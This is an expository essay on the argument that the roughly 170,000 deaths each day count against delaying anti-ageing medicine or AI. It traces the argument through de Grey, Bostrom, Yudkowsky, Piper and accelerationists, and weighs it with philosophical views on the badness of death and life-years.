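# The daily global death toll as an argument against delaying transformative technology

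## What the argument says and where its figure comes from

About 170,000 people die every day, so if a future technology could prevent most deaths, delaying it by a day would mean roughly that many more deaths. Longevity advocates make this argument for anti-ageing medicine, meaning still mostly hypothetical treatments that would slow, stop or reverse the bodily damage behind age-related disease. Accelerationists, who think AI should be developed as fast as possible, or at least faster than it is now, use it against proposals to pause or slow AI.

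The AI version of the argument depends on what AI might do for medicine. Transformative AI is AI able to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Proponents hope it would automate medical research, doing the work of a vast number of biologists and finding within years treatments that would take human researchers many decades. Some writers refer instead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that superintelligence could devise cures for all diseases and therapies that restore old people to youthful health.

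### The daily death toll

The number of deaths is the least disputed part of the argument. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024) tabulates the United Nations series, which gives 63,135,984 deaths for 2025. Divided by 365, that is 172,975 a day.

| Year | Deaths in the year (millions) | Deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 52.2 | 143,124 |
| 2012 | 54.8 | 150,123 |
| 2019 | 58.4 | 159,877 |
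| 2021 | 69.7 | 191,036 |
| 2023 | 61.7 | 168,909 |
| 2025 (projection) | 63.1 | 172,975 |
| 2026 (projection) | 63.6 | 174,349 |
| 2050 (projection) | 91.9 | 251,717 |

The last digits of the daily figure are uncertain, partly because the UN's estimates stop at 2023 and everything after that is projection. Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024) lists the next update as expected in July 2027. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*, part of the separate Global Burden of Disease study, gives a slightly lower count. It uses some 24,000 death registers, surveys, censuses and other sources to estimate 60.1 million deaths in 2023 (uncertainty range 59.0 to 61.1 million), or about 165,000 a day. The UN figure for that year is just above the top of that range. The gap of 4,000 deaths a day does not affect the argument, and "about 170,000"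 is a fair round figure for the mid-2020s.

Older texts give 150,000 deaths a day because that figure used to be right, while Bostrom's 170,000 is more recent. The UN series passed 150,000 in 2012. When the philosopher Julian Savulescu (2009) told the World Economic Forum that 150,000 people die per day, in a presentation written with Bostrom and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, he was rounding up by fewer than 2,000. The figure stayed in use after 2012, partly because other respectable sources still gave totals close to it. Our World in Data's *Causes of death globally* gives 55 million deaths for 2019, or about 151,000 a day, where the current UN series has almost 160,000. The World Economic Forum's *Global deaths* (2020), a graphic that many readers saw early in the COVID-19 pandemic, gave "nearly 150,000" based on data for 2017.

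The toll is rising because there are more people and more of them are old, not because medicine has got worse. The Global Burden of Disease study finds that annual deaths rose by about 35% between 1950 and 2023, while the death rate adjusted for age fell. In *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, Europe has 11.4 deaths a year per 1,000 people and Africa 7.5. Europeans live about 15 years longer on average, but Europe's population is much older. If the premises of the argument against delay hold, a day of delay in 2050 would mean around 250,000 deaths, nearly 50% more than a day of delay now.

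### Deaths "from ageing"

Longevity advocates often use a smaller figure, 100,000 or 110,000 deaths a day, which comes from a definition of death from ageing. In *Why it is a sin NOT to strive to develop medicine*, de Grey (2013) argues that conditions such as Alzheimer's are diseases of old age only because they are late stages of something that goes on throughout life. He therefore counts all the diseases of old age as parts of ageing, and whatever kills older people as death from ageing. He puts the share at two thirds of all deaths worldwide, roughly 100,000 out of 150,000 or 160,000 a day, and at about 90% in industrialised countries, where hardly anyone dies of malaria.

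His other descriptions of the figure differ a little. In Big Think's *The Future of Immortality*, the 100,000 are the people who die each day "from causes that young adults rarely die of". Freethink's *Aubrey de Grey* quotes him as saying 110,000, which is two thirds of 165,000. Two thirds of the 2025 toll is about 115,000, and the true share is probably growing, since the United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will occur at age 80 or later, up from 17% in 1995.

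The two definitions cover slightly different people. Only the one based on age at death includes an 85-year-old who dies in a car crash, and only the one based on cause includes a woman who dies of breast cancer at 35. "Two thirds" is a rough estimate under either definition, not a count of death certificates that list ageing as the cause. The category is still useful because it separates out the deaths that would mostly disappear if adults kept the bodies they had at 25. That makes 100,000 to 115,000 the natural figure for anti-ageing medicine. The full toll of 170,000 also includes childhood infections, accidents, deaths in childbirth and violence, so it suits only a technology that would deal with those as well.

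Annual versions of the figure vary with rounding. Savulescu converts 100,000 deaths a day into 30 million a year. *Arguments for the Development of Rejuvenation Therapies*, a summary of the case on the longevity site Fight Aging!, converts the same daily figure into 36.5 million and compares it with the Second World War, which it estimates killed about 8.4 million people a year.

### The premises

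Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. These deaths are losses that people ought to prevent.
2. A day of delay moves the technology's arrival by a day.
3. The technology would prevent most of these deaths.
4. No cost of going faster outweighs them.
5. Therefore each day of delay costs about 150,000 lives.

The conclusion keeps the traditional 150,000; on current counts it would be 170,000. Even before anyone disputes a premise, the arithmetic is loose, because "most" of 150,000 deaths is fewer than 150,000. A more careful version has three factors:

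*L* = *D* × *e* × *s*

Here *L* is the number of lives lost per day of delay and *D* is the daily death toll. The effective delay, *e*, is how many days later the technology arrives for each day that people hold it back, and *s* is the share of deaths that the technology would prevent. In the slogan, both *e* and *s* are 1. Suppose, for illustration, that each day of a pause delays the arrival by only half a day, because some of the work continues elsewhere or resumes faster afterwards, and that the technology would prevent two thirds of deaths. Then *L* is about 57,000, a third of the headline figure. If a pause does not delay the arrival at all, or if the technology prevents no deaths, *L* is zero. The size of *L* therefore depends on the second and third premises as well as on the daily death toll.

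Rejecting the first premise weakens the argument in a different way. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan, in Cato Unbound's *Nature Knew What It Was Doing* (2007), objected that longer life expectancy "does not save lives; it only forestalls death", since people who lived to 200 or 2,000 would still die eventually. He also doubted that death in old age is tragic. De Grey had already written, in Cato Unbound's *Old People Are People Too* (2007), that saving a life and extending one are the same thing. This is a fair point, because a surgeon who removes a burst appendix also only forestalls death, and the operation is no less valuable for that. But Callahan's remark does show that a count of deaths leaves out how much life each person loses. A treatment that gives one person another year and a treatment that gives another person sixty each count as one death averted. Someone who rejects the first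 premise for deaths in extreme old age, or who wants to count years instead of deaths, can accept every statistic above and still not accept that a day of delay means losing 150,000 lives in the sense the slogan suggests.

The multiplication does not use the fourth premise. If that premise fails, the deaths still count against delay, but delay also has a benefit to weigh against them. For anti-ageing medicine, the benefits usually proposed are avoiding overpopulation, boredom and expense. For AI, the main one is reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. People who want to slow AI down typically fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and think that more time would allow researchers to make that less likely. A delay that prevented such a catastrophe could save far more people than died during the delay.

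### Three claims that share the figure

The fourth premise can be false even if the other three are true, so two people can cite the same 150,000 daily deaths to make very different claims. The more modest claim is that people will die during a delay whom the technology would have saved. A supporter of a long pause can consistently accept this, just as a drug regulator can admit that some patients die during a trial and still insist on the trial. But a supporter who accepts it can't defend the pause by assuming that waiting does no harm.

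A stronger claim is that delay is wrong on balance. Savulescu uses the figure this way when he asks whether any problem that longer lives might bring is so bad that it is worth sacrificing up to 100,000 lives a day to avoid having to solve it. This test works well against boredom or strained pension systems, but much less well against a risk of extinction, where the answer is not obviously no. The claim that delaying AI is wrong on balance therefore needs an argument about how large the risk is and how fast it would fall with time.

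The argument also depends on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, which in this debate mainly means people alive now. They will all die without some medical breakthrough, so a delay that uses up their remaining years matters a great deal. On the impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people count too. Extinction would then mean losing everyone alive, 8.2 billion people in 2025 according to Ritchie and Mathieu's *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (2023), and also everyone who might have come after them. Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction can therefore justify a long wait.

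Bostrom reaches his overall judgment from a person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. His models suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for the sake of people alive today. Some delay can still be justified, since under many of the settings he tries, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

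The strongest claim is that delay is a kind of killing. De Grey came close to it in his Cato Unbound essay, where he argued that "our inaction today costs lives". He observed that courts punish a murderer equally whether the weapon is a gun or a booby-trap bomb that goes off much later, so the time between an act and a death makes no moral difference. He then applied this to people who fail to support anti-ageing research, on the ground that action and inaction are "morally indistinguishable". The bomb example supports only the point about time. He asserts there, without arguing for it, that failing to save people is as bad as killing them, and many ethicists reject that claim. Most people think that a good enough reason can justify letting someone die in cases where it would not justify killing them. Someone could therefore count the whole death toll against delay, and even conclude that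 delay is a mistake, without thinking that those who favour it are killing anyone.

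## From anti-ageing campaigns to AI accelerationism

Anti-ageing campaigners quoted the daily death toll to ask for money and attention. By "delay" they meant neglect, since governments, donors and most scientists were busy with other things and nobody was trying to pause the research. AI research now attracts enormous sums, and accelerationists use the argument against people who want to deliberately slow it down.

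### De Grey's slogan

The best-known version of the argument is de Grey's. He was an AI researcher before he turned to gerontology, and he has campaigned for some two decades for what he calls the defeat of ageing. Freethink quotes him as saying that each day he brings it forward is worth "30 World Trade Centers", or 110,000 people. The journalist Michael Finkel records a blunter version, in which the world suffers thirty World Trade Centers a day "and no one's doing a damn thing about it". The attack of 11 September 2001 killed about 2,750 people at the World Trade Center, so 110,000 deaths equal about forty such attacks. The difference hardly affects de Grey's point, which is that ageing should cause as much alarm as a terrorist attack, even though it kills people one at a time and nobody is to blame.

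De Grey usually talks about bringing the date forward rather than delaying it. The arithmetic is the same, but this version shows what one person's work can achieve. In his Cato Unbound essay, he says that he can change any particular person's life expectancy, including his own, only a little, but may save a phenomenal number of lives worldwide. If his entire career brought the date forward by one day, and the rest of the argument held, he would have saved 100,000 people. He told Big Think that this is good motivation whether or not he is one of them.

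This argument works only if more effort would defeat ageing sooner. De Grey argues in the Cato Unbound essay that it would, because the field is close enough to success that luck doesn't set the timetable, so "the sooner and harder we try to do it, the sooner we'll succeed". He admits that this was a minority opinion in 2007. Most biogerontologists, the scientists who study the biology of ageing, thought ageing was far too complex to postpone substantially within the lifetime of people then alive. If they were right, another year of campaigning would have made very little difference to when ageing was defeated.

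De Grey also uses the toll against people who think ageing is acceptable or even good. He calls their attitude the "pro-aging trance" and argues that when nobody could do anything about ageing, it made sense for people to convince themselves it was for the best instead of spending their lives dreading it. He thinks people hold on to this belief after the reason for it has gone, and defend it with worries about overpopulation, boredom and immortal dictators. In an interview with *Reason* magazine, he conceded that the birth rate would have to fall by an order of magnitude, and that this might be a severe problem. Like Savulescu, he asked only whether this problem would outweigh the lives lost.

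Readers of the press coverage disagreed about de Grey from early on. In MIT Technology Review's *Letters* (2005), William Cooper, the president of the University of Richmond, wondered how long it would take "Extenders" to outlive people humble enough to make way for the next generation. Donna Manobianco applauded de Grey's "courage, commitment, and audacity".

The campaign needed money for experiments. De Grey told Freethink that his first large study, on 1,000 mice, cost $3.5 million, that the next, on 2,000 mice, would cost between $5 million and $6 million, and that he spends most of his life trying to persuade wealthy people to fund such work. He also wants governments to fight a "COVID-scale war" on ageing. He points out that COVID vaccines reached the public ten times faster than any earlier vaccine, and he thinks this happened only because governments set aside the usual bureaucracy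 once they saw that voters wanted them to. He plans to produce convincing results in mice, after which experts would go on popular talk shows and public demand would push governments to act.

In their 2009 presentation at the World Economic Forum, Savulescu, Bostrom and de Grey said that the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States, should spend perhaps 1,000 times more on fundamental research into ageing. By an estimate from about 2004, that research received only 0.02% of the institutes' money, so the increase would have taken a fifth of their budget. They expected that bringing a cure for ageing forward would save about 30 million lives per year gained. They added that the investment would be worthwhile even for people who thought success unlikely. On that reasoning, a programme with only a 1% chance of bringing the cure forward by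 a year would save 300,000 lives on average.

That is a strong argument for a research budget, because the worst likely outcome is wasted money. But when a technology might kill everyone, the same reasoning also supports caution. If a 1% chance of saving 30 million lives counts in favour of speed, a 1% chance of losing eight billion must count much more heavily against it.

### Freitas's losses in books and dollars

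Robert Freitas (2002) argued in his lecture *Death is an Outrage* that the world was losing more than lives. Freitas designs medical nanotechnology, hypothetical machines small enough to work inside cells. He spoke at a conference of Alcor, an organisation that preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

Freitas used annual figures. He counted nearly 55 million deaths in 2001, of which about 52 million were "natural", meaning not caused by accidents, suicides or wars. That is about 142,000 natural deaths a day. The category is much wider than de Grey's deaths from ageing, since it includes, for example, children who die of malaria.

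His first estimate concerned knowledge. If each person's knowledge and memories would fill just one book, natural death destroys 52 million books a year. The Library of Congress held 18 million volumes, so the world was losing the equivalent of about three such libraries a year. The comparison exaggerates the loss in one way, because many people know much the same things, and much of what they know survives in other people and in writing. But death certainly destroys what belonged to one person, such as their memories and relationships, and it is hard to see how to count that in books.

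For the second estimate, Freitas combined economists' figures for the value of a life at each age with the number of Americans who die at each age, which gave an average of about $2 million per death. Applied to the whole world, this came to roughly $100 trillion a year, more than his estimate of all the world's tangible wealth and three times its annual economic output. The method takes some account of how much life each person loses, because the value of a life falls as fewer years remain. But it assumes that people everywhere die at the same ages as Americans, and it uses American values for countries where incomes are far lower. Economists also infer such values mostly from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, so the $100 trillion reflects how much people want to go on living, not wealth that anybody could otherwise have spent.

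Freitas then argued that faster progress was realistic. American life expectancy was rising by about 2.3 years per decade. At ten years per decade, it would rise as fast as people aged. He noted that the rate had jumped from 0.8 to 4 years per decade during the 1890s, and from 2 to 6 between 1910 and 1925. He thought new money and technology could plausibly bring it to ten within 10 to 20 years. Instead, American life expectancy at birth rose by less than two years in total between 2000 and 2023. The earlier jumps had come from sanitation, vaccines and other measures that mostly saved children, as Freitas knew. By his own figures, the expected age at death of a 70-year-old had risen only from 80 to 83 since 1850.

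His remedy was to have nanomachines clean out and repair every cell once a year, which would return people to a bodily age of their choice. He concluded "let's get on with it!", though he admitted that complete designs for many of these machines were a long way off.

### The dragon and the early launch

Freitas used charts, while Bostrom (2005) used a story, *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant*, which he first drafted in 2001. A giant dragon demands ten thousand men and women every evening. As it grows, it demands eighty thousand and finally a hundred thousand, the same figure that de Grey gives for daily deaths from ageing. The victims are always old, although old people in the story are as healthy as the young.

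Weapons, curses and poisons all fail, so people adapt. The king builds a railway to carry the victims to the dragon's mountain. Officials keep registers of whose turn it is, comforters travel with the doomed, and scholars called dragonologists study the dragon's physiology. Moralists say that ending up in the dragon's stomach is part of being human. The system takes up a seventh of the economy, which Bostrom notes was also the share the United States spent on healthcare.

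Eventually some dragonologists discover a material that can pierce the dragon's scales, and engineers petition the king for money to build a missile. The petition disappears while the king is leading his army against a tiger that has killed one farmer. A second petition is delayed by the annual budget, which includes another railway track to the mountain, and then by a war on rattlesnakes. The engineers take their case to the public, and the king agrees to a hearing. His adviser on morality says it is good that human life is finite, and a small boy says that he wants his granny back. The crowd sides with the boy, and the king funds the project.

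The work takes twelve years. A stray test missile hits a hospital and kills several hundred people, and the tests continue while rescuers are still digging out the bodies. The dragon kills 100,000 people a day, or several hundred about every five minutes.

A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells the king that everything is ready. The king works out that launching at once would save 700,000 people. But if the missile missed, building a new core would delay the project by about four years. He thinks for almost an hour, decides to wait, and orders the engineers to check everything again. On the night of the launch, a young man begs him to stop the last train, which is carrying his father and a thousand other passengers. The king refuses, because a change in the routine might disturb the dragon. The missile kills the dragon. The crowd cheers, but the king asks, "why did we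 start so late?" He thinks they could have killed it five or ten years earlier and saved millions of people.

In the fable, the years spent on tigers and budgets achieved nothing, and Bostrom plainly thinks them shameful. But nobody in the story blames the king for the final week's delay, which improved the chance of success. The fable's numbers allow a rough check of his decision. A four-year setback at 100,000 deaths a day would have meant about 146 million deaths, so an extra week of checks, during which 700,000 people die, is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point. Bostrom doesn't do this calculation, but the king must have weighed something like it during his hour of thought.

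The argument about AI involves the same choice, except that failure could be permanent. The king's engineers could build another missile if the first one failed, but if a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to try again. The possible loss would therefore be much larger than four years of deaths. An accelerationist can still reply that most proposed pauses are more like the lost petition than the final week, because they would use up years without making the launch safer. We can't tell from the fable which comparison fits, because that depends on what people would do with the time.

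Bostrom's own conclusion in 2005 was about ageing research, and he focused on the years it had been neglected. He called the search for a cure for ageing "an urgent, screaming moral imperative" and argued that if the cure arrived in 25 years instead of 24, more people than the population of Canada would die. He gave the rate as about 70 lives per minute, or just over 100,000 a day, and wrote that "we should stop faffing about".

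### Yudkowsky and the race to the singularity

By then Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI, had used the toll in his case for building superintelligence quickly. In his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which he began in 1996, he complained of a planet where 150,000 people die every day. He used "singularity" to mean the creation, through technology, of an intelligence greater than any human's.

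Yudkowsky (2000) uses the same figure in *The Singularitarian Principles* to explain why he wanted to bring about the singularity. He writes that "150,000 humans die" every day and that most of the survivors live in quiet desperation. He hoped that a friendly superintelligence would permanently end death and the other harms he lists, which include child abuse, poverty, torture and tyranny.

Elsewhere in the same document he gives three reasons against delay. First, leaving the singularity to a later generation would not change humanity's basic options, because somebody would eventually build a greater-than-human intelligence. Second, delay would condemn many people now living to die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live to see it. Third, any government powerful enough to force a long delay would probably drive the research into secrecy, where rogue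 states or terrorists might finish it.

Yet Yudkowsky does not seem to have based his timetable on the death toll. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he wanted to complete a self-improving AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, because he expected nanotechnology to produce weapons that could wipe out humanity. He thought a superintelligence could prevent this if it came first. His case for hurrying was therefore partly about preventing extinction, like the later case for slowing AI down, but he saw AI as the protection and nanotechnology as the threat.

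Yudkowsky knew that superintelligence might also be dangerous. *The Singularitarian Principles* says that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humans and might break them up for spare atoms. He even suggests that humanity might share the goal of building a superintelligence that was certain to exterminate it, since dying to create something better would be less pointless than dying of old age. Few people who cite the death toll today would agree, and the toll gives them no reason to, because a machine that kills everyone can't solve the problem of people dying during a delay.

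Yudkowsky later gave up the race. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes realising that for six years he had carefully avoided revising his plans. He had to stop, admit "I'm not ready", and say that he did not yet know how to build such a machine. He changed his mind because he came to think that a person can have a good argument that a plan is the best one available, carry it out as well as anyone could expect, and still die as a result. From then on he held that researchers must know how to make an AI do the right thing before they build a powerful one.

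The 150,000 deaths a day are a reason only to reach a good outcome sooner, though this does not make them any less bad. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the essay, argued that there is no use in reaching a plan's outcome faster unless the plan is known to lead to a good one.

Other commenters weren't convinced. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thought solving the safety problem would take longer than building the first powerful AI. A group that insisted on solving safety first would then probably lose the race, and its careful work would make no difference to the future. Yudkowsky replied that he had already worked out a handful of basic problems that other researchers were ignoring and that looked to him like "automatic killers". He thought nobody could see clearly what the problem required while watching rivals and the clock. Another commenter asked whether this reasoning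 would justify delaying every powerful technology until someone proved it completely safe, which nobody could ever do.

Supporters of a pause still have to answer the objections from Legg and the last commenter, that a pause by one careful group may achieve nothing if others carry on and that demanding certainty would mean waiting forever. Yudkowsky's own answer hardened over time, and by 2023 he was calling for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems.

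### The toll in the argument over a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Josh Cason, a Twitter user, objected that people with terminal illnesses might not live until Christmas and could not wait for a moratorium.

The journalist Kelsey Piper took up his objection in her essay *The Costs of Caution* (2023). She favoured slowing down, but thought he deserved a full answer. She began with the 150,000 people who die every day, nearly all of them from causes that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent, and the five million families who bury a young child every year.

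Piper then put rough numbers on the hope that AI could automate medical research. Only tens of thousands of top researchers work on biomedical problems, so many useful questions get no attention. If AI could do all of their work better than they do, the world might have the equivalent of hundreds of millions of them. Someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then expect a good chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

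Like Yudkowsky in 2000, Piper wrote about her grandparents. They were in their nineties, and she thought that hastening advanced AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She still wanted to slow AI development, because the risk of a catastrophe nobody could recover from seemed too high. She added that this judgement assumed little further progress on building AI safely, and that most of her hope lay in using the extra time to make that progress.

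In part of the essay, Piper corrected other supporters of caution who had asked why anyone would risk the world for trivial toys. She answered that people who fear AI and people who have great hopes for it both assume that today's chatbots are an early stage of something vastly more capable. Anyone who thinks AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone has little reason to assume it would be useless in medicine.

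### Accelerationist versions

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die by blocking an AI that could have saved them is "a form of murder". His investment firm, which published the manifesto, has large stakes in AI companies.

Andreessen gave no daily figure, and the causes of death he named were car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, whereas de Grey focused on ageing. Safer cars and better vaccines would take much less to develop than a cure for ageing, so this version of the argument does not depend on superintelligence. But it covers far fewer than 170,000 deaths a day. Piper weighed the deaths against the risk of catastrophe, while Andreessen put "existential risk" on a list of enemy ideas. His manifesto contains no estimate of that risk, so readers cannot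 tell from it how large the risk would have to be to justify slowing down.

He did name some allies, among them the pseudonymous founders of effective accelerationism, often written e/acc. This online movement began in 2022, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as Beff Jezos. Its early texts started from thermodynamics, describing life, intelligence and economic growth as results of a general physical tendency to capture and use more energy, and urged people to go along with that tendency. Supporters often mention deaths from disease when they argue against a pause, but the death toll argument and the argument from physics do not depend on each other.

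Matthew Barnett argues for developing AI faster for the sake of people alive today. He is an AI researcher who in 2025 co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work. Barnett thinks that AI could greatly reduce deaths from age-related disease and make people much richer, so people alive today have a great deal to lose by waiting. At the present rate, more than 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay. He argues that people who face near-certain death from ageing may reasonably accept some risk from AI for a chance to escape it, and he thinks the risk is low enough to accept.

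The heads of AI laboratories have tended to talk about cures rather than daily deaths. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help to end all disease, perhaps within about a decade. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz the same year that his father had died of a rare illness in 2006, and that within a few years a new treatment had made most cases of it curable. Amodei brought this up because critics had called him a "doomer" who wanted to slow things down. Like Piper, he felt the harm delay could do but did not conclude that every safeguard was a mistake.

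His example is also easier to check than most uses of the death toll, because the treatment arrived and patients had died shortly before it did. Nobody yet knows whether superintelligence will bring the cures or whether it will be safe.

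## Whether every death in the count is the same kind of loss

In the daily death toll, a child who dies of malaria and a 90-year-old who dies in her sleep each count as one. Most people react differently to the two deaths, and if their reactions are right, many of the 170,000 deaths are smaller losses than the slogan implies.

In the Cato Unbound exchange of December 2007, de Grey divides deaths into early ones, "bad" late ones that follow years of illness, and "good" late ones, such as dying in one's sleep at a fairly advanced age without any chronic disease. Many people want doctors to prevent the early and the bad deaths and to leave the good ones alone. De Grey objects that this ignores the view of the person who died, who may have been enjoying life and might not agree that the death was fine. He also thinks medicine can't prevent many bad late deaths without postponing the good ones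 too, because frailty makes old people likely to die, and people who stay robust will mostly stay alive, whatever their age.

If he is right about frailty, it is hard to support curing Alzheimer's and heart disease while opposing much longer lives. But here he treats the longer life as a side effect of preventing illness, and asks only whether it is bad enough to outweigh the benefit. This part of his argument therefore doesn't show how much the extra years are worth.

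Callahan, who was 77, replied from experience. One of his children had died a few months after birth, and everyone considered that tragic. When his mother died of cancer at 86, nobody did, and people at her funeral said she had lived a good and full life. He had never heard anyone call it a tragedy that Socrates or Einstein is dead. He also saw no obvious connection between age and satisfaction among people past 55 or 65.

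De Grey answered that more life can be worth having even if satisfaction doesn't keep rising, since "it just needs to stay above zero". He then compared deaths in old age with deaths in infancy. He said that until 1800 at least 40% of babies died before their first birthday (historians' estimates are usually nearer a quarter), and that people accepted this because they could do nothing about it. Nobody now thinks those babies' deaths didn't matter. He concluded that a death at 2,000 would be just as tragic as one at 200, 20 or 2.

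The comparison shows that people make peace with losses they can't prevent, so a calm funeral is weak evidence that the dead person lost little. But de Grey concludes much more than that. Callahan's mother may have lost something well worth saving and still have lost far less than her grandchild did.

Diana Schaub, a political scientist who also took part, said she would rather give money to fight malnutrition and the childhood diseases that stop so many people from reaching "three score and ten". Her reasons are that children who die lose most of a normal life and that there is a better chance of saving them. De Grey's example of the booby-trap bomb doesn't address these reasons, because neither is about timing.

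### What a death takes away

Philosophers who think death is bad for the person who dies mostly explain this by what the person misses. Bradley (2020), in *How Bad Is Death?*, suggests that this "deprivation account" may be considered the received view. In John Broome's version, which Bergstrom (2014) quotes, a person who dies loses the rest of their life, and the loss is as bad as the rest of that life would have been good. We measure the loss by comparing the life the person had with the life they would have had if they hadn't died then.

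The main objection to treating death as a loss comes from Epicurus, who argued that death can't harm people because they no longer exist to suffer it. If he was right, the child with malaria loses no more than the 90-year-old, since death harms neither. His argument therefore doesn't support the view that only deaths in old age are acceptable.

On the deprivation account, deaths differ in how much they take away. Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970) compares Keats, who died in his mid-twenties, with Tolstoy, who died at 82. Keats lost more because he missed many years that Tolstoy had, but that doesn't make Tolstoy's loss trivial. Bradley points out that, on this account, the badness of a death doesn't depend on how good the person's earlier life was. Callahan's mother had a good and full life, which may have comforted her family, but on this view it didn't reduce what she lost. Her age matters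 only because she probably had few years left.

How many years of life a person loses by dying depends on what medicine could have done for them. An 85-year-old who dies of a heart attack today might otherwise have lived another six years or so, perhaps with several illnesses. If doctors could have given her back the body she had at 25, she would have lost decades of healthy life. Judging how bad the deaths in the toll are therefore requires specifying what the technology would have done for the people who died.

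This is harder to judge when something else would soon have killed the person anyway. Suppose the 85-year-old also had a cancer that would have killed her within months. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, the heart attack deprived her of only those months, which seems too small a loss. Jeff McMahan's *Death and the Value of Life* (1988) discusses this as a general problem for the deprivation account. Old people often have several diseases that could kill them, so curing one may give them very little extra time, while treating all the diseases together could give them a great deal. This is one reason de Grey wants to treat ageing as a whole.

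On the deprivation account, his claim about a death at 2,000 could be true in a world without ageing. People's risk of dying would then be about the same every year. With a constant yearly risk *m*, the average remaining life is 1/*m* years at any age. At a risk of one in a thousand, a 20-year-old and a 2,000-year-old could both expect another thousand years, so both would lose the same by dying. Today, how much a person loses by dying depends heavily on their age.

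This assumes that later centuries would be as good as earlier ones, which the philosopher Bernard Williams denied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), he thought premature death was a misfortune but was glad that people are not immortal, because nobody could keep their present character and stay attached to life forever. Ronald Bailey, a science journalist, replied in the Cato Unbound exchange that people who found hundreds of healthy years unbearable could stop taking the treatments. Even if people might run out of reasons to live after many centuries, that is a poor reason to discount the first few extra decades.

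### Deaths and life-years

Preventing a death only postpones it, so the value of doing so depends on how much longer the person lives. Suppose a five-year-old is about to die of malaria and an 85-year-old of heart failure, and doctors can save both. Without any new treatment for old age, the child would then live to 80. Each patient accounts for half of the benefit if we count deaths prevented, but if we count years of life gained, the shares depend on how much longer medicine can keep old people alive.

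| What medicine can do for old people | Years the child gains | Years the 85-year-old gains | The 85-year-old's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two years | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| Restore the body of a 25-year-old, once | 130 | 55 | 30% |
| Keep the body young indefinitely | about 1,400 | about 1,400 | 50% |

The child's figures include the treatment the child will receive in old age. A patient restored once to age 25 then ages normally to 80, which takes 55 years. The last row assumes, as Bostrom does, that everyone's yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

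Counting life-years also changes the estimated loss from a day of delay. About 115,000 people a day die of ageing on de Grey's definition. If the delayed treatment would have given each of them two more years, they lose 230,000 life-years. Saving the roughly 13,700 young children who die each day (five million a year) would gain over a million life-years. These children make up only about 8% of all deaths, but they lose more than four times as many years as the people who die of ageing.

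With a treatment that restores youth once, the order reverses. The 115,000 would each lose 55 years, or 6.3 million in total, while the children would lose about 1.8 million. Someone can therefore defend the large daily figure by counting years as well as deaths, but only if they expect real rejuvenation rather than modest improvements. De Grey concedes part of this in his Cato Unbound essay, where he says that objections to an expensive treatment that postponed deaths by only ten or twenty years are far more reasonable than objections to defeating ageing.

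Adding up years also gives odd results. In *The Value of Life*, the philosopher John Harris (1985) compares a drug that gives 121,000 people one more month with a drug that gives 1,000 people ten more years. The first adds more time in total, 121,000 months against 120,000. Most people would still choose the second, presumably because ten years is long enough to live a substantial part of a life and a month usually isn't.

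Harris also notes that if a new person replaces everyone who dies, the world contains the same number of life-years however long each person lives. An 85-year-old's death then doesn't reduce that total, though she still loses the years she would have had. The argument against delay, as longevity advocates make it, therefore depends on what particular people lose, not on how much life the world contains.

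### Fair innings

So far, only the years ahead of a person have counted, but many people also care about how many years that person has already lived. The "fair innings" view, named after a player's turn to bat in cricket, is that everyone should have a reasonably long life, traditionally about seventy years.

Harris sets this view against what he calls the anti-ageist argument. According to that argument, everyone who wants to go on living values "the rest of our lives", and nobody knows how long that will be. A 17-year-old and a 70-year-old who both want to live therefore suffer the same injustice if someone lets them die unnecessarily. Harris finds this largely convincing but thinks there is something unfair about a very old person surviving at the expense of someone who has barely had a life. On the fair innings view, people who die before seventy have missed part of their fair share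 of life, while years after seventy are a bonus that older people may have to give up so that others can reach that age.

The economist Alan Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, develops the idea of a "fair innings" for health policy. He describes the common feeling that people who die early have been "cheated" and that people who live past the normal span are "living on borrowed time". He thinks the quality of a life should count as well as its length, so someone who reached seventy after decades of severe illness may not have had a fair innings. He finds that the fair innings principle requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would.

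Health economists often measure the benefit of treatment in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which give a year of life less weight if the person is in poor health. Curing a young person usually gains more QALYs because the young have longer to live, so efficiency favours treating them. *QALYs and ageism* (2000) notes that critics call this "utilitarian ageism". Full rejuvenation would remove this reason for preferring the young, since an 85-year-old could gain as many years as a 20-year-old. The fair innings reason would remain, because the 85-year-old would still have had 65 more years of life.

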